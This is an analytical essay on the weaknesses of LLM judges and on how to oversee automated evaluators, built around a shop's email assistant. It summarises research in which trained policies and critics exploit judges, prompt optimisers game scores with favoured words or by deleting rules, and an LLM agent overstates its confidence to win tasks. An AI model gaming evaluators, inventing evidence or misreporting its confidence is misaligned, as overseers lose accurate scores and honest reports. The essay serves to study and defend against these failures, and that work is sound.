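The comparison warrants caution because it rests on three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with verified answers. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted about half of their training to the critic, so each step put less optimization pressure on the policy's solutions. This may explain some of the stability.

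Debate helped more when the judge was worse. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, a critique improved its reliability, and letting the policy answer the critique improved it further. With both the critique and the answer, the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge with a critique alone.

A side experiment suggests that exploitation spreads so easily because a model can use one weakness in a judge on nearly every problem, whereas a mathematical skill may apply to only some. When the researchers cut the number of training problems to a fifth, what the model learned from verified answers transferred much less well to new problems, but what it learned from the judge's scores was less affected.

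### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic also has an incentive to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy collapsed as a result. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words kept the contest balanced, but critics still learned to quibble over wording and write in capital letters. Against the handicapped judge, they also invented quotations.

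The critic's instructions made little difference. Its standard prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because conceding earned no reward. A principal who prompts a model to be honest but rewards it for winning should expect the reward to affect its behavior more than the prompt does.

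Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that lies because its job is to test solutions as hard as possible, like a lawyer arguing one side. That is defensible as long as the solutions improve. But the 150-word limit that restrains a dishonest critic also restrains an honest one, which may need more space to explain a subtle error. In another experiment, critics trained with the correct answers learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well, but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the truth.

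Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research Update*, ran a similar experiment with a less hopeful result. By Kenton and colleagues' account, solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections as training went on. Kenton and colleagues think the results differed because Wells's problems were too easy. The policy could already solve most of them, so Wells's team restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments) to leave room for improvement. That may be the reason, but the experiments also used different models and training methods, and nobody has tested these differences separately. Solutions improved in both experiments, and critics exploited the judge in both when they could, so the findings conflict less than they first appear to.

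Experiments without training help show when a critic is useful. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, picked the best of up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming problems. When they picked by the judge's verdict alone, the chosen solutions became more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Optimising the critic as well brought only a small gain, which could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of models. Debate clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings and gave no benefit in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

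The furniture shop could meet the first condition by giving the critic access to the payments system. A critic that reads only the email and the reply has no more information than the judge about whether a refund was sent, so it can do little more than question the reply. Courtesy is even harder for a critic to assess, because there may be no decisive fact to cite. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics and say that debate may work less well where correctness is a matter of judgement.

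Simpler remedies did worse in these experiments. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side than when it scored them one at a time. Landesberg had found that direct comparison made a judge much better at choosing among existing answers, so an improvement in selection may not carry over to training.

### Several judges with the same blind spot

A policy that fools one judge may not fool five. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection a panel offers when its members' scores are averaged. Suppose there are J judges, each with errors of variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the panel's error is

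σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

so J judges are worth only J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7, and a panel of any size is worth less than two.

Searching for high scores increases the harm that the panel's remaining error can do. If v is the variance of that error and someone picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, the expected overestimate of the chosen candidate's quality is at most √(2v log K), leaving aside errors that raise every candidate's score equally. Suppose each judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and the owner picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts. The bound is 3.7 points with one judge, 2.9 with five judges whose errors correlate at 0.5, and 1.7 with five independent judges.

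Disagreement among the judges is an unreliable warning sign. The expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, which shrinks as the correlation ρ between their errors rises. Averaging the judges' scores also removes less error as ρ rises, so a panel can agree closely even when averaging has done little to improve its accuracy.

Analysis of the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates a reply by two points, the scores are the same as for a reply that is two points better. Telling these cases apart requires an outside measure of quality, such as a human label. With only one such measure, however, random error in the human label cannot be distinguished from an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, such as a human label and an exact check.

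How similar judges' errors are in practice depends on how developers choose the judges. In earlier experiments that Afrin and Shihab summarise, panels of reward models often reduced overoptimisation, and they worked better when the models already differed before learning from preferences. However, all the members still shared some flaws. Wang tested whether wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges would also fool a Llama judge. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, but some of those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges did. This gives some support to mixing model families. Liu and colleagues' policy fooled two judges at once, but both were OpenAI models.

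### Taking away the judge's last word

A policy can exploit a judge without any change to the policy's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats training, selection and prompt rewriting as three ways of producing the same failure. Prompts are easier to inspect than weights, but a bad instruction in a shared prompt affects every later answer.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running a system on contracts, compliance policies and code. One language model rewrote the system's prompt, and the system kept versions that scored better. In one case, a rewritten prompt told the system to fill its explanations with words that the judge scored highly. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system got no better at finding defects. In another case, a faulty label marked a correct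 finding about missing tax clauses as wrong, so the model rewriting the prompt deleted the tax rules from it.

In one case, an optimiser was used to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. It replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the scoring program couldn't read, so the program recorded a 3 for everything. Because human ratings clustered near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken prompt as its best version.

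Editing this judge's instructions mostly failed to improve it. Across 54 code directories, four rounds of rubric changes left its exact agreement with the reference scores between 42.6 and 46.3 percent, no better than at the start. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 percent.

The same judge had agreed on 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning, or 80 percent. Its overall agreement was 28 out of 54, so it agreed on only 16 of the other 39, or about 41 percent. Overfitting is the natural explanation, but some of the drop may reflect errors in the scores for those 39 directories, which came from a model tuned to imitate senior engineers. The engineers themselves had scored the 15 used for tuning.

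Wahi proposes making the judge's verdict advisory. A language model still reviews each proposed change, but fixed rules can reject a change it has approved, and it can't override their rejections. The rules limit the number of edits and examples, block instructions to read files or run commands, and check that the output format is intact. The system then tests each accepted change and reverses it if the pass rate falls. It also includes a few cases that can't be passed legitimately, so a perfect score means cheating has occurred.

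In about fifty rounds, the rules rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of those had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The rules caught some bad changes, but Wahi didn't compare the final results with those of a system without the rules.

The checks also depend on the judge more than they appear to. On the contract tasks with free-form answers, an LLM judge decides whether each case passes, so a change that exploits the judge would raise the pass rate and be kept. The best evidence of real improvement comes from one of these tasks, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out cases. A larger held-out set would still guard only against overfitting to particular contracts, because the judge has the same weaknesses in both groups.

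### What each remedy assumes about the judge

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts remedies by whether they make the score represent more of what people want, limit the optimisation, or change how the evaluator and policy adapt to each other. A principal choosing between remedies may find it more useful to compare what each assumes about her judge.

| Remedy | What must be true of the judge | A case where it fell short |
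|---|---|---|
| Stop early, or penalise distance | It is accurate on outputs close to the original ones | The penalty didn't prevent exploitation for Liu and colleagues |
| Use a more accurate judge | Training is unlikely to reach its remaining errors | The gold judge itself was open to persuasion |
| Average several judges | Its errors differ from those of the others | Shared errors survive averaging, as Afrin and Shihab prove |
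| Add a critic | It can tell a sound objection from a spurious one | Critics exploited the judge for Wells and colleagues |
| Let fixed rules overrule it | Its worst errors break a rule that a program can test | Favoured vocabulary raised the score in Wahi's system |

When a model is trained on an automated judge's scores, which replies the judge misscores matters more than its overall accuracy. If the judge overrates every reply by one point, all its scores are wrong, but they are still safe to train on because the ranking is unchanged. An error on just one reply in a thousand may be dangerous if the model can learn to produce that kind of reply every time.

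Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else in the training prevents it. In every set-up they tried, a policy trained on a judge alone learned to exploit that judge. One response is to keep changing the source of reward. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model k times during training would add βd log k to the final quality. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same each time, and that people can still judge the new outputs correctly.

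Fixed rules are the shop's best remedy where a fact is on record. If a program looks up each promised refund, the assistant's wording can't change the result. The judge can grade the rest, and a critic with access to the order history may help it. The owner should still read some of the trained assistant's replies herself, because all of these measures might miss a weakness nobody anticipated.

Before training, the judge passed 80 percent of replies, and she estimated from her earlier audit that people would pass 68 percent. Suppose that after training the judge passes 95 percent, and she estimates from a new audit that people would pass 66 percent. The judge's pass rate has risen 15 points, but the replies customers get are probably no better than before.

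## When to hand over the judgement, and how to check the one who judges

An audit shows the shop owner how far the judge's scores are from human judgement on average, but she must also decide who has the final say on each reply. Suppose she gives the final say to her support manager, who sees the judge's score beside every draft. The manager then formally makes every decision, but how far she does so in practice depends on how much she knows when she decides and what she gains by finding out more.

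### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, an agent recommends a project to a principal who can always overrule him. If she has learned what each project is worth to her, she picks her favourite. If she hasn't, she approves his recommendation, because some of the alternatives are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse. He then has real authority without formal authority.

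The manager is in the same position when she hasn't read the customer's email. She can reject a draft that the judge scored 9, but she has no reason to expect her guess to be better than the score.

The model also predicts how much the principal will try to learn. Let B be the value to her of her favourite project, and αB the value she can expect from the agent's favourite. She learns the projects' values with probability E, and he learns them with probability e. Her expected payoff is

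EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of learning

The marginal value to the principal of investigating (E) is (1 − αe)B. She therefore investigates less when the stakes (B) are small, when the agent's preferences are close to hers (α close to 1), or when he is likely to be well informed (high e).

For example, suppose B is 1, α is 0.9 and learning reduces the manager's payoff by E²/2, so her best choice is E = 1 − 0.9e. She informs herself about 55 percent of the drafts if the judge has the information it needs on half of them, but only 19 percent if the judge has it on 90 percent. The average value of the decisions rises from 0.75 to 0.85, so her behaviour is sensible, but the judge now has real authority over most of the drafts.

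Overload and urgency both lead a principal to check less. The more subordinates she has, the harder it is to look closely at any one of them. When a deadline is short, she makes only a cursory check, or none if she trusts the agent enough. A manager with four hundred drafts to approve before lunch faces both pressures.

Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in this loss of control. They find that firms do best when bosses are somewhat overloaded, because an employee who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. An LLM judge presumably works the same way whether or not anyone overrules it, so delegating to one brings the loss of control without this advantage.

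The manager can recover some control without reading everything. If an agent might propose something harmful but can supply evidence that is easy to verify, the principal can withhold approval until he has ruled out the harm. For example, the manager could reject every draft that mentions a refund unless the payment record is attached.

### How a better AI can reduce human effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model to an employee who works beside an AI. The employee must work to learn what each action is worth, and succeeds with probability e. The AI learns it with probability E, without effort. If the AI has the final say, her work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the return on her effort is proportional to 1 − E. As the AI improves, she works less and may "fall asleep at the wheel". Giving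 her the final say raises her effort, but she can still fall back on the AI's choice.

Suppose effort e costs the employee e²/2. Her favourite action is worth 1 to her and 0.9 to the principal, whose own favourite is worth 1 to the principal. Working alone, the employee learns everything and the principal gets 0.9. Now add an AI that succeeds 44 percent of the time and has the final say. The employee's effort falls to 0.56, and the principal gets 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.56 × 0.9, or about 0.72. The AI would have to succeed 89 percent of the time for the principal to do as well as with no AI. The example is generous to the employee, who never fails when she works alone, but it shows how a useful tool can lower the quality of decisions.

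If the employee keeps the final say and values the AI's choice half as much as her own, the principal gets 0.80 instead of 0.72. If the AI succeeds 95 percent of the time, the principal does better by giving it the final say (0.95 against 0.92). The paper's formula for this kind of loss mistakenly inverts a ratio and would favour the AI in both cases.

Athey and colleagues conclude that when human effort responds strongly to the quality of the AI, the principal may prefer an "unreliable" AI, one made deliberately less capable, to keep the employee working. She may even prefer an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices the employee dislikes enough to work to avoid them. This seems a poor remedy for an evaluator, because some of the deliberate mistakes would reach customers. The principal can get much the same effect by planting errors that she knows about and can remove.

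### When more information makes decisions worse

A reviewer may also work hard but want something different from the principal. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies a principal who sees an algorithm's prediction and then either acts on it or passes the decision to an agent. The agent also sees the prediction and has information of his own.

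Suppose holding back a draft costs the owner $1 and sending a wrong one costs her $10. She would hold any draft with more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The manager, who has to rewrite any draft she holds, acts as if holding one cost $3, so she holds a draft only if that chance is above 30 percent. She therefore sends drafts with a 10 to 30 percent chance of being wrong, which the owner would hold.

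Xu proves that delegation is strictly better for the principal if and only if the agent's information could move his estimate to either side of this range. This condition means that the principal would agree with the agent's decision whichever way the information pointed.

Suppose a draft's score implies a 35 percent chance of error. If the owner acts on the score alone, she holds the draft, which costs $1. The table shows what happens if the manager reads the draft and decides instead. In each row, the manager's two possible estimates are equally likely.

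| What the manager learns by reading | Her estimate afterwards | Her decision | Owner's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 32% or 38% | holds either way | $1.00 |
| A moderate amount | 20% or 50% | sends at 20%, holds at 50% | $1.50 |
| A lot | 5% or 65% | sends at 5%, holds at 65% | $0.75 |

A moderately informed manager does more harm than a poorly informed one, because she learns enough to change her decision but not enough to change it in a way the owner would accept. For the same reason, requiring a person to decide every case can make some decisions worse than they would be with no person involved.

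A more accurate score can also make things worse. Suppose 15 percent of drafts are wrong, and the manager, on reading them, suspects 90 percent of the wrong ones and 25 percent of the right ones. Without a score, a draft she suspects has a 39 percent chance of being wrong, so she holds those drafts and sends the rest. The owner's average cost is $0.50 a draft.

Now a judge sorts the drafts into a safer two thirds, of which 8 percent are wrong, and a riskier third, of which 29 percent are wrong. In the safer group, a suspicious draft has only a 24 percent chance of being wrong, which is too low for the manager to hold it, although the owner would. She therefore sends everything in that group, including suspicious drafts she would rightly have held without the judge. The average cost rises to $0.78, even though the judge gave her no false information.

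In Xu's model, the best response is to make the algorithm less informative about the safer cases while keeping it as informative as possible about the risky ones. Xu acknowledges that people who notice this may stop trusting the algorithm. A simpler option for the shop is to have somebody else do the rewriting, so that holding a draft makes no more work for the manager than for the owner. Both remedies require the owner to know how the manager's preferences differ from her own. The model also assumes that the manager correctly combines the score with her own reading, which real people often fail to do.

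### Trust in values, beliefs and reach

The same questions arise when the owner considers letting the judge decide some cases alone. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) separates three things she has to assess: whether the system's values match hers, whether its beliefs are accurate, and its reach (the actions available to it).

Universal delegation means that the principal is willing to hand over any decision to the system. Even if she were certain that the system shared her values, she would need what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust: whenever she learned that the system expected some quantity to be at least t, she would have to expect it to be at least t too. If the system's values might differ from hers, she would have to believe that, once she knew its beliefs and values, the system would share every preference she then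 had between two actions. Almost no system or person could meet that standard.

In context-specific delegation, the principal considers only whether the system would do better on the decisions likely to come up. In one of the paper's examples, Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he chooses, so if he shared her values, delegating to him would give her an average of 2.33. But Bob adds either 4 or −3 to every payoff when deciding, so he sometimes opens boxes he shouldn't and leaves good ones shut. Delegation then gives her an average of 1.92, slightly less than she gets alone, because the harm from his distorted values outweighs the benefit of his information. With better information or a smaller distortion, she should delegate.

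Greater reach alone can justify delegation. In another example, Bob shares Alice's beliefs and values, but she can choose among three boxes and he can also choose two better ones. Her decisions earn 0.67 per box on average, while his earn 1.90. Greater reach can also do harm, because a system with more options may face decisions in which it can lose more.

For the shop, this suggests letting the judge settle replies about delivery dates, where its beliefs are accurate and a mistake does little harm, while the owner handles cases like the widower's bed. It also suggests treating any change in what the judge is allowed to do as a new decision. Good scores on wording, for example, don't justify letting it issue refunds. The framework assumes that the system acts on stable beliefs and values, which Herrmann and colleagues admit may not be true of language models. It is mainly useful for helping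 people avoid treating evidence for one kind of trust as evidence for another.

### Confidence as a bid for work

A principal who decides case by case whether to delegate often relies on the system's own stated confidence. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study what happens when the system benefits from getting the work in *The Confidence Game*. In their game, a user can do a task herself, which is expensive but certain to succeed, or pay an AI agent a smaller fee. The agent reports high or low confidence before she chooses, and keeps the fee even if it fails.

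Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the two-round game. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure to bad luck. The agent could then claim high confidence in a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

The researchers put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so any false report had to come from the incentives. It claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never understated its chances on the easy tasks, reporting high confidence on 98 percent of them.

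In a second test, the model had to estimate its own chance of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly.

| | Asked directly | Asked within the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 10 points | 19 points |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 29 points | 14 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The loss in the middle row is the hardest to repair because the model's reports on right and wrong answers had moved closer together, so they carried less information. If the model had instead added ten points to every report, a user could subtract them. Arghal and colleagues applied the reporting behaviour from the first test to a simulated user and calculated that it destroys 68 percent of the gains from delegation. Even a user who knew exactly how the agent misreported could recover only about 29 percent of that loss.

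The model played a game with an explicit fee, and the user was a mathematical rule rather than a person. The shop's judge earns no fees, but the owner would give it the same incentive if she trained it with a reward for every case it settled without a human. She might do this without noticing, because she wants it to settle cases. She should instead reward it for confidence that matches its accuracy.

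The owner also needs evidence from the cases she doesn't delegate. In the game, the user learns how good the agent is only when she uses it, so an agent that expects to fail can sometimes protect its reputation by reporting low confidence. The owner can avoid this by recording the judge's verdict on every case, including those it passes to a person, and comparing those verdicts with the person's decisions.

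### Who monitors the monitor?

The judge is there to catch the assistant's mistakes and the manager to catch the judge's, but both of them need checking too. Tirole shows that a human supervisor's pay is easy to arrange as long as the supervisor and the worker can't make private deals. The principal pays the supervisor the same amount whatever the report says, so the supervisor has no reason to lie.

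This fails when the worker can secretly repay the supervisor for a favourable report. The two then choose the report that earns them the most money in total and share the gain. In Tirole's example of the production engineer, the reports become worthless because the principal has nothing to compare them with. Long relationships make such deals easier to enforce, which may be why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a second kind of deal, in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop looking.

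The email assistant can't bribe the judge, but judge exploitation can have a similar result. The owner might borrow the practice of rotation, but changing judges would help only if the new judge had different weaknesses.

Fixed pay has another flaw, which matters more for the manager. It removes her reason to lie but gives her no reason to look. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, explains the problem with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one every night without counting. If she pays the bonus for reporting no mismatch, he will report none, again without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count.

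Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count the money to be sure of being paid.

In a more formal example, Rahman works out payments that make checking worthwhile. We can adapt them to Ann's till, using as the unit the amount that would just compensate Bob for the effort of counting. If Ann takes money on a share p of nights, she pays Bob 1/p for correctly reporting a mismatch and 1/(1 − p) for correctly reporting none. If he guesses, he earns 1 on average, whichever answer he gives. If he counts, he earns 2 on average, but the effort offsets 1 of that. He is therefore indifferent between guessing and counting, and slightly higher pay makes counting the better choice. If p is 5 percent, the payment for catching a mismatch is 20 units.

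The scheme fails if Bob can find out which nights are tests. In Rahman's formal example, the tested worker could tell the monitor, and both could then avoid the effort.

### Planting errors among the cases

The owner can use the same idea to keep the manager checking drafts. Suppose a check takes the manager 1 unit of effort and always finds an error if there is one. Catching an error is worth 20 units to her, perhaps part bonus and part satisfaction. If a share q of the drafts are wrong, a check brings her 20q on average, so it is worth the effort only if q is at least 5 percent.

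| | Share of drafts with errors | Average gain from a check | What the manager does | Real errors sent, per 1,000 real drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's approvals are wrong 6% of the time | 6% | 1.20 | checks | 0 |
| Judge improves to 2% | 2% | 0.40 | stops checking | 20 |
| 2%, and the owner plants errors in 4% of cases | 5.9% | 1.18 | checks | 0 |

Customers receive more wrong replies after the judge improves, because nobody catches the errors that remain. Planting errors in 4 percent of drafts restores the checking. About 5.9 percent of drafts then contain errors (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.02), and any planting rate above about 3.1 percent would be enough.

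Restoring the checks isn't always worth it. In a queue of 1,000 drafts, 40 are planted and about 19 of the others contain real errors, so the manager makes about 52 checks for every real error she finds. If an error costs the shop only 20 times as much as a check, she was right to stop. Planting drafts makes sense when an error costs the owner far more than catching it earns the manager. A false promise about a large refund might be such an error.

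Real reviewers are also less predictable than this one. In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied how closely a firm monitored its employees during their normal work. Many employees behaved roughly as the cost-benefit calculation predicts, but many others didn't respond to the change. The difference was related to how well they thought their employer treated them. So some managers would keep checking even when the judge improves. Secretly planted test cases might make a conscientious manager feel distrusted, though the experiment didn't examine them.

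The best-known field example is airport screening. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts recorded images of weapons and other prohibited items into X-ray images of real bags. The system records whether the screener spots each one and displays the result immediately. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. In laboratory searches, people also miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, so inserting extra targets may help even a screener who is already trying hard.

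Airport screeners see too few inserted images in a short period for a reliable measurement, so researchers advise pooling results over a longer one. The shop would have the same problem. If the manager catches 90 percent of planted errors in the long run, her result on a batch of 40 will typically be off by about 5 percentage points.

The inserted images also have to be numerous and representative, because the viewing angle or the clutter in the bag makes some much harder to spot than others. Catching them shows that a screener can find threats like those in the library. It can't show how many real threats get through, since real threats are too rare to measure this. For the shop, the best planted errors are probably real mistakes by the assistant that somebody found later, though these leave out mistakes that nobody has found.

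Rahman lists other organisations that run covert tests. Retailers hire mystery shoppers, police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they hand them in, and companies that pay people to check images online mix in some whose quality they already know. The online example is closest to the shop's case, because the planted images do no harm when a reviewer misjudges them. The owner needs the same safeguard. To keep planted drafts from reaching customers, her software should remove every one after the manager's decision, whether or not the manager caught the error.

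The owner can also plant errors in the drafts that the judge grades. This will show which kinds of error the judge misses, though it won't motivate the judge to grade more carefully.

### Raw and corrected records

Once the manager is correcting the judge, the shop has two success rates. The raw rate is how often the judge's verdict was right before anyone changed it. The corrected rate is how often the final decision was right. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, relates them by a simple formula, in which c is the share of the judge's errors that the reviewer catches:

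corrected rate = raw rate + (1 − raw rate) × c

Azevedo uses "masking" to describe how a good corrected rate can hide a poor raw one. In one example, a system is right 67 percent of the time and the reviewer catches 70 percent of its errors. The corrected rate is 90 percent, which makes the system look 35 percent better than it is. Someone who removes the reviewer because the results are so good will get 67 percent. Azevedo therefore argues that a system's authority should depend only on its raw rate.

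The shop's corrected rate could stay at about 95 percent while everything behind it changed:

| | Judge's raw rate | Errors the manager catches | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 82% | 70% | 94.6% |
| April | 75% | 80% | 95.0% |
| July | 92% | 35% | 94.8% |

Between January and April the judge gets worse and the manager makes up for it. By July the judge has improved and the manager has largely stopped checking. An owner who sees only the last column can't tell that in April she needs to repair the judge and in July she needs to find out why the manager is checking less.

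The raw rate also shows how much review the shop needs. To reach a target p, the manager must review at least this share of the judge's verdicts:

(p − raw rate) / ((1 − raw rate) × c)

With January's figures, the manager would have to review 63 percent of the verdicts, chosen at random, to reach a target of 90 percent. She could not reach 95 percent even if she reviewed them all. Azevedo supports the wider theory with simulations and a partly reconstructed workflow, not with measurements from working organisations, but these two formulas are just arithmetic. They assume that the manager never replaces a correct verdict with a wrong one. If she did so for 5 percent of correct verdicts in January, the corrected rate would be 90.5 percent.

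It is easier to save the judge's original verdict than to find out whether it was right. The manager's changes show only the errors she caught. If she overturns very few verdicts, the judge may be excellent, or the manager may not be checking, or she may be afraid of being blamed for overriding it.

Planted errors help to separate these explanations. Suppose the manager overturns 12.6 percent of the judge's verdicts on real drafts and catches 70 percent of the planted errors. If she catches real errors at the same rate and overturns only wrong verdicts, the judge is wrong on 12.6 / 0.7, or 18 percent, of real drafts. If the planted errors are easier to spot, so that she catches 90 percent of them but still only 70 percent of real errors, the same calculation gives 14 percent, which is too low.

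The human audit sample provides an independent check, so for each draft the shop should store the judge's first verdict, the manager's decision, any blind verdict from the audit, and whether an error was planted in it. It should leave planted drafts out of both success rates. Otherwise, a week with many planted drafts would look like a week in which the judge or the manager had changed.

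## How people review a score they have been given

Reviewers sometimes see what is wrong with a score, have full power to reject it, and still let it stand. Several things make the support manager less likely to stop the draft that promises free wardrobe collection, even though she knows the shop doesn't offer it.

An automated judge's score can anchor a reviewer. She may start at the judge's 9 and subtract a point or two, when she would have given the draft a 2 if she had read it without seeing the score. Checking takes time, and rejecting a draft takes more, because somebody has to write another. She may also trust the judge because it has been right about most drafts so far. And if a customer complains, a mistake is easier to explain if she agreed with the judge than if she overruled it.

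Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to signs that it isn't. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to prefer human judgement even where an algorithm does better. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) cite evidence for both, including research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, although it still outperformed humans. Whether people trust a machine too much therefore depends on the situation, and some of the reasons are fairly well understood.

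### When a mistake costs more because the judge advised against it

Blame is the easiest of these pressures to model precisely. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) describe a reviewer who wants what the principal wants, except that a mistake is worse for her if she made it against a recommendation. The recommendation itself creates her disagreement with the principal, whereas Xu's manager, who had to rewrite any draft she held, disagreed with the owner before any score appeared.

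Suppose holding back a good draft costs the shop $1, sending a bad one costs $9, and correct decisions cost nothing. The manager weighs these costs as the owner does, except that a mistake counts double for her if she made it against the judge's advice.

| Mistake | Cost to the owner | Cost to the manager if the judge advised sending | Cost to the manager if the judge advised holding |
|---|---|---|---|
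| Holding a good draft | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sending a bad draft | 9 | 9 | 18 |

If a draft has a probability p of being bad, the owner's expected loss is 9p if she sends it and 1 − p if she holds it, so she would hold any draft with more than a 10 percent chance of being bad. When the judge advises sending, the manager compares 9p with 2(1 − p) and holds a draft only if its chance of being bad is above 2/11, or about 18 percent. When the judge advises holding, she compares 18p with 1 − p and holds any draft with more than about a 5 percent chance of being bad.

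Suppose the judge advises sending a draft, and the manager reads it and correctly puts the chance of a false promise at 15 percent. She sends it, although the owner would want it held. Because she read the draft carefully and weighed the judge's advice correctly, incompetence does not explain her decision.

Her extra costs can make the judge's advice worse than no advice. Suppose she reads 200 drafts and correctly estimates that 100 have a 15 percent chance of being bad and the other 100 have a 2 percent chance. Without a judge, she holds the first group and sends the second, for an expected loss of $103. A judge that approves every draft gives her no new information, but she now sends both groups, and the expected loss rises to $153. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some situations every possible way of giving recommendations is worse than giving none.

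McLaughlin and Spiess argue for two explanations of why a mistake made against advice weighs more, but they don't test either. The first is institutional pressure. A doctor who harms a patient after departing from standard practice has more to explain than one who does so while following it. This pressure is often lopsided. A court that releases a defendant against advice may face an outcry if he reoffends, but nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved. The second explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If people measure results against what they would have got by following the advice, only a mistake made against it feels like a loss. When losses weigh twice as much as gains, this gives exactly the doubling in the table.

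The main proposed remedy is for the algorithm to give no advice when it is unsure. Little information is lost in those cases, and the reviewer can rely on her own. If saying "don't know" adds no penalty to either choice, there is always a way to use it that does at least as well as the human alone and the machine alone. Replacing the advice with a score doesn't solve the problem, because the manager will probably read a 9 as advice to send.

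The model predicts the most distortion in doubtful cases. A manager who is certain that a draft is wrong sees no risk of rejecting it by mistake, so the extra blame for that mistake shouldn't affect her. Fear of blame therefore can't fully explain why she would let through a promise she knows is false.

### A wrong mark with the right answer beside it

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist stating whether each of the five answers was correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh. The others saw one with only one correct answer, which deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system.

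Each teacher then gave her own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved mark. A teacher who kept the 5 would be off by 3 points.

| | Mark too harsh (work deserved 8) | Mark too lenient (work deserved 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, colleague's mark | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Average error, AI's mark | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Estimated effect of the AI label | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| 95 percent interval | 0.10 to 0.50 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

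When the mark was harsh, the AI label increased the teachers' error by 0.30 points, or 22 percent, after adjusting for their subjects, regions and backgrounds. The raw averages differ by only about 14 percent. When the mark was lenient, the label made no clear difference, but that result is weak by itself because the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues did find that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks when they analysed both together.

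The label's effect was much smaller than the error that remained under every label. Even when the 5 was attributed to a colleague, the teachers' own marks were off by 1.4 points on the good work and 1.9 on the poor work, although the correct mark was easy to work out. Anchoring on the 5 is the obvious explanation, but the experiment can't show how much of the error it caused, because no group marked the work without seeing the 5. Some teachers may also have thought that counting correct answers was too crude a way to mark.

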